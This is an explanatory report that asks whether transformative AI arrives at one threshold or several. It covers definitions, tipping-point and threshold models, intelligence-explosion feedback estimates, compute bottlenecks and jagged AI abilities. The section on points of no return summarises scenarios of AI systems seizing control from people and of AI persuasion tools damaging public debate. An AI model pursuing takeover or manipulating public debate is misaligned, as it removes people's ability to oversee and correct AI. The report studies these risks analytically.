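# Is transformative AI one threshold or several?

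## What does "transformative AI" mean, and what is a tipping point?

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Funders, researchers and governments use the term for the largest effects the technology might have, and forecasters often give it a single date, as if it were one event. Some researchers do expect one decisive advance that leads to the rest. Others expect AI to change technology, the economy, politics and society at different times, and still others expect gradual change with no sharp tipping point.

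The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about what "threshold" means. The word can mean a round number on a chart, a level past which a change keeps itself going, or the last moment at which anyone could still prevent an outcome. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wanted a term for AI's impact on the world and set aside questions such as whether a machine could be conscious. His short definition covers any AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He chose those two events because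 he thought both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

That wording leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a detailed definition. AI meets it by fitting any one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that then becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind over half of world wages, without help and for about what it costs to employ people. The tasks are those of 2016, so new kinds of job do not move the bar.
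- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

So the founding definition already had several routes in it. The science route starts in technology, the jobs route in the economy, and the surveillance and weapons route mostly in politics. The definition doesn't require AI to reach them all at the same time. Even the jobs route contains two tests that AI might not meet at the same time. Pay differs so much between countries that AI might be able to do the work behind half of world wages but still not be able to do most of the world's jobs. But all three routes lead to one kind of outcome, a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is probably why later writers found it natural to ask for "the" date of transformative AI.

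Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. For example, AI might become able to do most jobs while laws kept people in those jobs, or it might remake civilisation in a way that the detailed definition doesn't list.

Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They tended to underestimate the size of the change it describes, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar and usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, either world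 war, or the later "industrial revolutions" that brought electricity and computers. By this standard, a technology as important as electricity would not count as transformative.

### Three levels of transformation

Other writers have used less demanding definitions. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found four definitions in use, including Allan Dafoe's, which covers AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". To make sense of these definitions, they looked at what transformative changes in the history of technology have in common.

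Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's answer is practically irreversible change. A change passes this test if, once it has happened, no motivated group could reverse it, even with the knowledge and resources such a group might have. Electricity passes because so much now depends on it that removing it would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. Nuclear weapons pass because they permanently changed the calculations of great powers. The test does not depend on the size of the change. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and now almost impossible to displace, is their example of the same kind of lock-in on a small scale.

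They then add two dimensions. Breadth is how many aspects of life a change reaches, and extremity is how large the change is for its time. From these they build three levels:

| Level | What the AI could lead to | Historical analogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
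| Radically transformative AI | Change just as broad, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The labels are easy to confuse because Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative AI. Their middle level is much more modest. In this report, "transformative AI" on its own has Karnofsky's meaning.

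Researchers also disagree about where some technologies belong. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put surveillance and autonomous weapons on the lowest level, as changes to policing or to war, while Karnofsky thought the same technologies might drive a transition as large as the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that their placement is open to challenge, since surveillance could entrench authoritarian rule and autonomous weapons could bring on a war between great powers. Placement is difficult partly because breadth and extremity make four combinations, and their scheme has only three levels. They say that they kept to cases where the two rise together, for practical reasons. A change that is extreme but confined to one domain, as the effect of nuclear weapons on war arguably was, has no level of its own.

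Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are careful not to claim that AI will move through these levels in order, although the image of a ladder suggests it will. Steam power and the domestication of plants began as single technologies and led to radical change. Nuclear weapons transformed war but, at least directly, led to no broader change. Radical change might also arrive without a smaller change first as a warning. They add that no single technology has clearly produced radical change by itself, while clusters of technologies, together with social conditions, seem to have done so. AI may be better understood as a method that yields such a cluster (language processing, computer vision, robotics) than as one invention.

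### Ability and effect

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by their abilities. AGI is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how many tasks it must do and which people it must match, which is one reason observers looking at the same systems disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Karnofsky took his definition of it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

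The term AGI can cover a wide range of abilities, as a scale by researchers at Google DeepMind shows. The research group Convergence Analysis uses this scale in its discussion of transformative AI. A "competent" system outperforms at least 50% of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least 90%, a "virtuoso" system at least 99%, and a "superhuman" system everyone. The scale rates generality separately, so a program can be superhuman at one game without reaching any level of general ability.

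Neither general ability nor a transformative effect on the world guarantees the other. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that speeds up science enormously by reading the literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, yet lacks many ordinary human abilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that wider use of surveillance tools that already existed when they wrote could irreversibly change the power of states, in which case AI would cross a political threshold without any technical advance.

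Conversely, a very capable system may change little for years. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* calls this delay the "diffusion gap", the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. The post gives even odds that the gap will be shorter than ten years, so two dates for "transformative AI" might be a decade or more apart even for someone who is sure what the technology can do. Convergence Analysis also distinguishes the date of development from the date of transformation, but it expects the interval to be short, especially if the AI consists of agents that act on their own goals without waiting for anyone to adopt them.

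Karnofsky's detailed definition uses both capability and effect. Its science and jobs routes describe what AI systems are capable of, while its surveillance and weapons route describes what a technology has done. A laboratory could therefore meet the jobs condition on the day it finished training a model, even if no workplace had changed yet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define their levels by potential, arguing that nobody can be certain of an effect in advance. That is reasonable for planning, but it means readers have to check whether a forecast of "transformative AI" is about an invention or a changed world.

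### A line on a curve

The simplest kind of threshold is a line that someone draws across a smooth curve. A child who grows from 149 to 150 centimetres may now go on a fairground ride, but her growth has not changed. Karnofsky's "over half of world wages" is a line like this. So is $100 billion in profit, which Microsoft set as one of its thresholds, according to the survey of definitions in the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*. An economy does not start to behave differently at that figure.

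Such cutoffs are still useful because they let people settle bets and say in advance what they will do when a number is reached. But people choose the number partly for convenience, and moving it from 50% to 40% changes the date of the "threshold" without changing any belief about the world.

### Tipping points and feedback

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change feeds itself and continues without further push. The term spread through the sciences after 2000, and scholars have added many other features to its definition. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) counted 23 distinct features across the definitions it reviewed. The most careful recent attempt to clarify the term is *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), which requires three properties: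 feedback that amplifies the change, a level at which a small extra push has a large effect, and persistence, meaning that the system does not drift back by itself.

The feedback condition has a simple mathematical form. Let *g*, the loop gain, be the amount of further change that one unit of change produces on its way round the loop:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

If *g* is 0.9, a push of 1 produces a further 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the total approaches 10. The feedback multiplies the push tenfold, but there is still no tipping point. If *g* is 1.1, each addition is larger than the last, and the fiftieth is over a hundred times the size of the original push. This is why a microphone squeals when it is held too close to its loudspeaker. Feedback runs away only if *g* is above 1, so evidence that AI progress or AI adoption "feeds on itself" is not enough to show that either will run away.

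Tipping can be slow. An ice sheet past its tipping point may take millennia to collapse. Not all researchers require every property, either. The definition in Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on tipping in climate and society, includes tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible. Self-propelling change is common to the definitions, and it distinguishes a tipping point from a line drawn on a curve.

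Abrams and colleagues make two further points that complicate the search for a single tipping point. First, a tipping point is seldom a fixed value of one quantity. In their example, the spread of electric cars depends on the price gap with petrol cars, charging stations, battery range, social influence, policy and the price of petrol. Dense charging networks may tip the market where policy support is weak, and expensive petrol with generous incentives may tip it where chargers are scarce. The threshold therefore depends on all six quantities, and a critical price gap can be named only if the other five are held fixed. Second, some systems tip because conditions change too fast, at levels the systems could have survived had the change been slower. Abrams and colleagues give the example of ecosystems under rapidly rising carbon dioxide. Such systems may have a critical rate of change but no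 critical level.

### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced the classic model of tipping among people in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has their own threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined a crowd of 100 people in a square, with exactly one person at each threshold from 0 to 99.

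The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

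In general, let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing at the first level where F(r) = r, that is, where the people willing to riot at the current level are exactly those already rioting. Granovetter tried this with thresholds on a bell curve around an average of 25. While the curve was narrow, about six people at most ended up rioting. When he widened it past a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, the number leapt to nearly 100, with the average threshold unchanged. He admitted that he had no sociological explanation for the jump. It comes purely from how individual decisions add up.

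Granovetter's model doesn't show that real societies depend on one person in a hundred, because it assumes that each person acts exactly when the number of others acting reaches their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with people who sometimes act a little early or a little late. Tipping was still possible with this small amount of noise, but the extreme sensitivity to who happened to be in the crowd largely disappeared, because when there was a gap in the thresholds, someone usually acted early and kept the cascade going. Noise also started some cascades in crowds that otherwise had too few instigators. Macy and Evtushenko still accept Granovetter's main point, that a cascade can stop at a level that is a poor guide to what people want.

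### Fast growth without tipping

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last people adopt them. The steep middle of the curve often isn't a tipping point, though it looks like one on a chart.

The economist Peyton Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, sets out the mechanisms that can lie behind adoption curves. In the simplest one that gives an S, contagion, people adopt when they come across someone who already has. If p is the share of people who have adopted and λ is how readily they catch the habit, then

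dp/dt = λ × p × (1 − p)

Growth is slow at the start because there are few adopters to learn from, fastest when half the population has adopted, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt. If λ is a yearly rate, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/λ years, which is a little over four years for a λ of 1 and about thirteen months for a λ of 4. The same rule holds throughout in both cases. There is feedback, but adoption can take off from any handful of users without first having to reach a particular level. In Granovetter's crowd, by contrast, a gap in the thresholds can stop the process. Young gives an example in which adoption levels off at 50% and stays there.

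People cannot reliably tell these mechanisms apart by looking at adoption curves. Young plots two S-curves that look almost identical, but only one could have come from contagion. Adoption by contagion can never accelerate once half the population has adopted, however much people differ from one another, whereas adoption through a threshold process can. A threshold process can also grow faster than exponentially in its early stages, which the simple contagion curve never does. A steep chart of AI adoption is therefore weak evidence of tipping unless we also know how the growth rate changes or what is driving it.

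Researchers use this distinction to judge actual technologies, and their judgments can seem rather subtle. Abrams and colleagues judge that the spread of smartphones had network feedback and lock-in but lacked a sharp threshold, so they do not count it as tipping. Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025), in *Positive Tipping Points*, say that Norway's car market did pass a tipping point for electric cars, around 2012. They base this on a feedback loop in which more electric cars led to cheaper and better batteries and a stronger reason to build chargers, which brought in more buyers. But Norway also gave buyers subsidies and privileges such as access to carpool lanes, and while a government is supporting a change, it is hard to tell how much of it would continue without that support.

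### Hysteresis

Once a system has tipped, restoring the earlier conditions may not restore it. This is called hysteresis, and it means that reversing a change takes more than causing it did. In a shallow lake, for example, fertiliser washes in, algae bloom and cloud the water, and the plants on the lake bed die from lack of light. Without those plants to hold down the sediment and compete with the algae, the lake stays murky even if the flow of fertiliser falls back to the level at which the algae took over. To clear the water, people have to cut the flow far below that level or dig out the sediment.

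Granovetter's crowd can show the same thing if people may also go home when too few others are rioting. In the earlier example, changing one person's threshold from 2 to 1 set off the riot. If that threshold returns to 2 once all 100 people are rioting, nobody stops, because each person sees 99 other rioters. Even if 97 people stopped for a moment, leaving only the instigator and the two people with threshold 2, the person with threshold 3 would see three rioters and rejoin, and the rest would follow. The same 100 people with the same thresholds can therefore settle at one rioter or 100, depending on what happened earlier.

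Changes that pass a tipping point vary widely in how hard they are to reverse. Abrams and colleagues put the loss of ice sheets and the extinction of species at one end, as changes people cannot undo on any timescale that matters to them. Dependence on fossil fuels is in the middle, reversible at great cost over decades. Near the other end is a messaging platform that everyone uses because everyone else does, and that its users could leave if they arranged to move together. Only the changes hardest to reverse meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test of practical irreversibility, so an AI-driven change could pass a tipping point and still not count as transformative on any of their levels.

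### Points of no return

A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer change an outcome. It may come well before the outcome is visible. In his essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied the idea to the risk that AI systems seize control from people. He argued that the most important date for anyone trying to prevent this is when they lose the ability to reduce the risk much, which might be years before milestones such as the world economy doubling in four years.

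In one of his examples, a laboratory has built and contained a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them to stop. In another, fairly weak AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In a third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the problem seriously, although AI is not yet very capable at anything else.

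The persuasion case might well involve a tipping point, with polarisation causing more polarisation, but the laboratory case need not, because people there have simply run out of time. Abrams and colleagues note that a slow-moving system can recover after briefly overshooting its tipping point, provided conditions return to the safe side soon enough. In such a system, the point of no return comes later than the tipping point, and a rescue is still possible between the two.

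It is not always clear which of these moments a forecast refers to. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Muehlhauser explained that this meant a decent chance that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution would be more or less locked in by then, not necessarily that it would already have happened. There may also be no single date. Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose their influence over the future gradually, over several years, and that the loss might already have begun.

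## Why might one threshold decide everything?

People who expect one decisive threshold usually put it at the point where AI systems can do the work of the researchers who build them. After that, they argue, each generation of AI would help build the next one faster, and the resulting systems would surpass people in most fields and soon transform the economy, politics and society. Those three domains would then have no independent thresholds worth forecasting, because the threshold in technology would determine what happened in them.

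One threshold decides everything only if progress accelerates once AI does the research and very capable AI quickly changes everything else. Nearly all the mathematics and data are about the acceleration.

### From Good's machine to automated AI research

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The philosopher Toby Ord, who quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that this argument works only if each machine can design a successor that is even better at designing machines.

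Karnofsky widened the idea from designing machines to science in general. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* he wrote about AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which he called PASTA. He didn't expect everyday life to give much warning of it. He compared the forecast to watching water warm from 21°C to 66°C, when it isn't bubbling yet but anyone who knows the boiling point can tell that it will. The analogy makes forecasting AI look a little easier than it is, since water has a thermometer and a known boiling point. Karnofsky admitted that experts would fiercely dispute any scale of AI ability, and he relied instead on trends such as the size and cost of models.

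More recent versions of the argument require less than the automation of all science. Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider AI that automates only the part of AI research that improves software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data. Better chips need factories that take years to build, but a company can use a better model to help develop the next one almost immediately.

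*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest current statement of the case for a single threshold. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). An AI system produces roughly 500,000 tokens doing research that would take a person a day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's, the same computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ.

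Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, also argue that gradual change can have sudden results. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of nuclear fission. If each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one further neutron, the reaction dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away, although the physics is the same. They suspect that brains crossed some threshold too, since a human brain is much like a chimpanzee's but three or four times larger, and only humans have gone to the moon.

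Yudkowsky and Soares also say that nobody knows where such a threshold lies for AI, and that their main conclusion doesn't depend on there being one. They would expect the same outcome if AI passed human ability slowly. They see a possible threshold mainly as a reason to act early.

### The feedback model

Fission has a number that separates the reactions that die out from those that run away. Economists have looked for an equivalent in AI research, mostly by borrowing a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let R be research effort. Then

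dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers will improve software by a smaller percentage each year, because good ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Once AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives

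growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ + φ − 1)

The growth rate therefore rises as A rises only if λ + φ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, that is the same as saying that

r = λ / (1 − φ)

is greater than 1. In plain terms, doubling research effort eventually multiplies the software level by 2^r. This makes r the counterpart of the loop gain in the microphone example, except that a value below 1 here means slower and slower growth, with no final stop.

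Suppose λ is 1. If r is 1.2, the exponent λ + φ − 1 is about 0.17, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 12%. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before, and in the equation infinitely many doublings take only about nine times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25. Each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 16%, so the next one takes about 19% longer.

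Progress could still jump when r is below 1, because millions of automated researchers would join a few thousand human ones. Davidson and Houlden therefore model the initial speed-up separately from r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They expect a significant extra acceleration around when AI surpasses the best human scientists, which puts them between the sceptics and those who expect an extremely rapid and sustained rise. They also say that guesswork strongly influences their results.

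### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published the latest estimates of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models, they compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast software had improved.

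Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Only language models have a 90% interval wholly above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, are consistent with either acceleration or slowdown.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and an r of about 1.4, and calculate how fast progress would become if AI had taken over all the research, r stayed constant and nothing else slowed progress. If the first doubling of software efficiency took 4.5 months, as recent doublings have, each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times today's pace.

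This timetable depends heavily on the inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas the Jones model normally assumes that researchers get in each other's way. With a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if r stays the same and about three years if r is 1.2. Even three years would be very fast compared with any other technology.

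The larger problem is the data. Ho and Whitfill note that counting papers in one field misses ideas from others. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on a technique that computer vision researchers inspired. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate, because they had only the average rate.

They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's own growth since 2022. Each year, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model software roughly tripled. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort, r comes to about 0.96, just below the threshold. The true figure may be higher, because this method leaves out research done elsewhere, which Ho and Whitfill think grew more slowly. Chan and colleagues warn that it could instead be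 lower, because computing power grew quickly throughout the period and some of the gains credited to software may have been possible only with larger machines.

### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers may be waiting for computing time.

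Ho and Whitfill assume that research combines labour and computing power in a standard way, with computing power given two thirds of the weight. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips then raises research effort by only about 26%. The effective value of r falls to a third of the original estimate, so a range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6. At those values, progress would jump when AI took over the research and then slow down. If researchers can make no progress without more computing power, there is no explosion, whatever the value of r.

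The result therefore depends on the assumption about how labour and computing power combine, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses changes in the relative prices of the two to estimate how readily one can replace the other. In its baseline estimate they are good substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. The conclusion reverses if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but consider the question open.

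This objection would seriously weaken the case for a single threshold, because it rules out the acceleration in software. A slower feedback loop would remain, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. But that loop depends on factories, power stations and customers, so the economy would have to change along with the technology.

### How strong the feedback is now

The estimates of r describe what would happen if AI did all AI research. AI does only part of it so far, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the existing loop already sustains itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. They take r to be 1, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which requires about 15%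 more research productivity per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this requirement with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still uncertain. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. The required 15% per point would have meant a gain of about ninefold.

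So the loop probably did not sustain itself over that period, but the margin is smaller than it looks. With an r of 1.4, as in the worked example by Chan and colleagues, the requirement would fall from 15% to about 11%. The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising.

### Growth spurts and ceilings

AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. It does best where it can check results quickly, such as making existing code run faster, and less well where tests are slow and expensive, such as designing a new model. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI improves only one. Even if that process became free, the cost of training would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, an acceleration that stalls when the other process becomes the bottleneck.

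A related weakness is that most of the models treat an improvement in AI's abilities as if it were an increase in the amount of AI. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would probably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two kinds of improvement. In its model, automated researchers become cheaper to run at one rate, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls at another. If that share falls slowly, cheap labour accumulates on the tasks that AI can already do well. Models that omit this distinction could also underestimate the effect of better AI, since Chan and colleagues note that it may be impossible for any number of mediocre researchers to replace one genius.

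Time is another limit, since a large training run can take three months or more. Ord shows that the length of each cycle of the loop matters more than the usual equations suggest. An infinite number of doublings can fit into a finite period only if the cycles become shorter without limit, which he thinks is very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that growth would climb from its present rate to a much faster but steady one, then level off as AI approached some ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise calls sustained explosive growth a strong assumption, because friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve.

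The single-threshold view is compatible with all of this, since it doesn't require infinite growth. A few years of acceleration that ended far above human ability would be enough. But the view then depends on where progress would stop, which nobody has measured. Ord lists several possible stopping points, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. Some of these could be well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible.

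### How rare sudden jumps are

An older objection is that large jumps in technological progress have been rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once. For example, computer chess made a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years. The research group had verified about five jumps worth more than roughly ten years and knew of several other likely cases, though its search was incomplete. It saw no convincing reason to expect AGI to be an exception.

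AI Impacts also responds to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select for the ability to do physics or build rockets, so it is weak evidence of how suddenly those abilities appear when someone is trying to produce them. AI developers are trying, so they should come across worse versions first. Human success may also owe as much to language, which let people share their inventions, as to better individual brains.

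The group gives a similar reply to the idea that a company could make millions of copies of the first human-level system overnight. Companies can copy any software cheaply, but a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse and already had many copies. The 20 million automated researchers would likewise take over from a large number of slightly weaker ones.

These are good reasons to doubt that AGI will appear in one sudden jump. They count less against an intelligence explosion, which AI Impacts accepts would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. It doubts an explosion because feedback loops are common but very rarely become powerful enough to dominate. It said that quantitative models suggesting very fast growth could change its mind. Such models now exist, but their inputs are too uncertain to settle the matter. The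 historical record therefore gives an intelligence explosion a low starting probability, which evidence about r and computing power can raise or lower.

### From the laboratory to everything else

Even a complete intelligence explosion would at first happen inside a few data centres. Chan and colleagues expect its effects to spread because companies and governments would use the new systems to invent other technologies and to act in the world. Medicine and manufacturing might gain decades of progress. Politics could change too, because states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research or operations might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive.

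But the systems might not be equally good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly becomes better at the skills that improve AI but not at those that matter most to the economy. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the skills that AI research uses most. AI could therefore keep rapidly improving itself while remaining mediocre at other tasks, such as managing people. Crossing one threshold would then not lead to crossing the rest, at least until the narrow systems found better ways of learning everything else, which Cunningham and colleagues consider possible.

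In July 2026, Ord made a different objection, which applies even if AI becomes superintelligent at everything it can learn in a data centre. He compared such a system to a brilliant new graduate. It might be the best applicant for an entry-level job in any profession, but it would not be ready to run Apple, which takes knowledge of the company's culture, trusting relationships, and experience of crises and business cycles. Some of this takes calendar time, and Ord suggested that the gap between superintelligence and senior-level competence might add anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

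Defenders of a single threshold can reply that AI would not have to learn as a person does. A million copies could work in different offices and pool what they learned, and simulations could supply some of the rest. Ord allowed for this, but copies can't gain experience of events that haven't happened yet, such as the next recession. A better reply is that AI could do some important things without being able to do a senior job. Breaking into computer networks and designing better AI both depend much less on years spent inside an institution, so the balance of power could change while AI was still learning to run a company.

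Ord's argument is therefore a reason to expect the effects of an intelligence explosion later, but not a reason to think an explosion less likely. (He does think one is unlikely, but for other reasons, including doubts about whether AI can supply the rare conceptual ideas that research needs.) The delay would add to the one caused by slow diffusion, and it would vary from job to job. If AI took six months to master some kinds of work and 20 years to master others, its economic effects could be spread over a generation even if they had a single cause.

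## Why might there be several thresholds?

Ord's comparison with a brilliant graduate applies even if AI's abilities all advance together. Many people who expect several thresholds doubt that this will happen. AI systems are already much better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder.

### Jagged abilities

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave an example from a year earlier. The best models then answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to determine whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

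Toner gave several reasons why jaggedness might last. Training works best on answers that a computer can check, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy. A programmer can paste a code base into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants relies on clumsy web portals, partly outdated guidance and knowing whom to phone. Military systems, unlike a scientist's AI assistant, face people trying to fool them. Some work that looks purely intellectual also depends on handling physical objects. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and rebuilds them when they don't quite work.

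Better training may solve the problem of checking answers. Adversaries will probably remain a problem for longer, since attackers can use better AI too.

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the evaluation group METR estimated the size of some of the gaps. It used each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For science questions, contest mathematics and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. For operating a computer through its screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

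If one ability is *k* times behind another and both double every *d* months, then the delay between them is

lag = d × log₂(k)

With a gap *k* of 50 and a doubling time *d* of four months, the lag is just under two years, which matches METR's own estimate. So a gap that looks enormous on a chart may be fairly short in time. But the formula works only if both abilities grow at the same rate, and Tesla's self-driving system doubled its horizon only about every 20 months. Over 20 months, software horizons would double five times while driving doubled once, so the gap would grow 16-fold.

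METR's data were noisy and came mostly from tasks that suit AI. In its 2026 page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. But its software tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody knows how much horizons vary across this work for the newest models.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

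In a 2026 essay, Toner argues that AI is likely to meet the common definitions of AGI at widely different times because its progress is jagged, with much stronger abilities in some areas than in others. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met them all at about the same time. One of OpenAI's definitions requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the AI researcher François Chollet's requires the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Toner points to serious claims that AGI arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other experts still thought it was at least a decade away.

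The February claim appeared in *Nature*. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that people count as generally intelligent without being perfect or mastering every subject, so AI shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three tiers of evidence they used. The lowest is basic literacy and conversation, the next is expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two, and accepted that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary".

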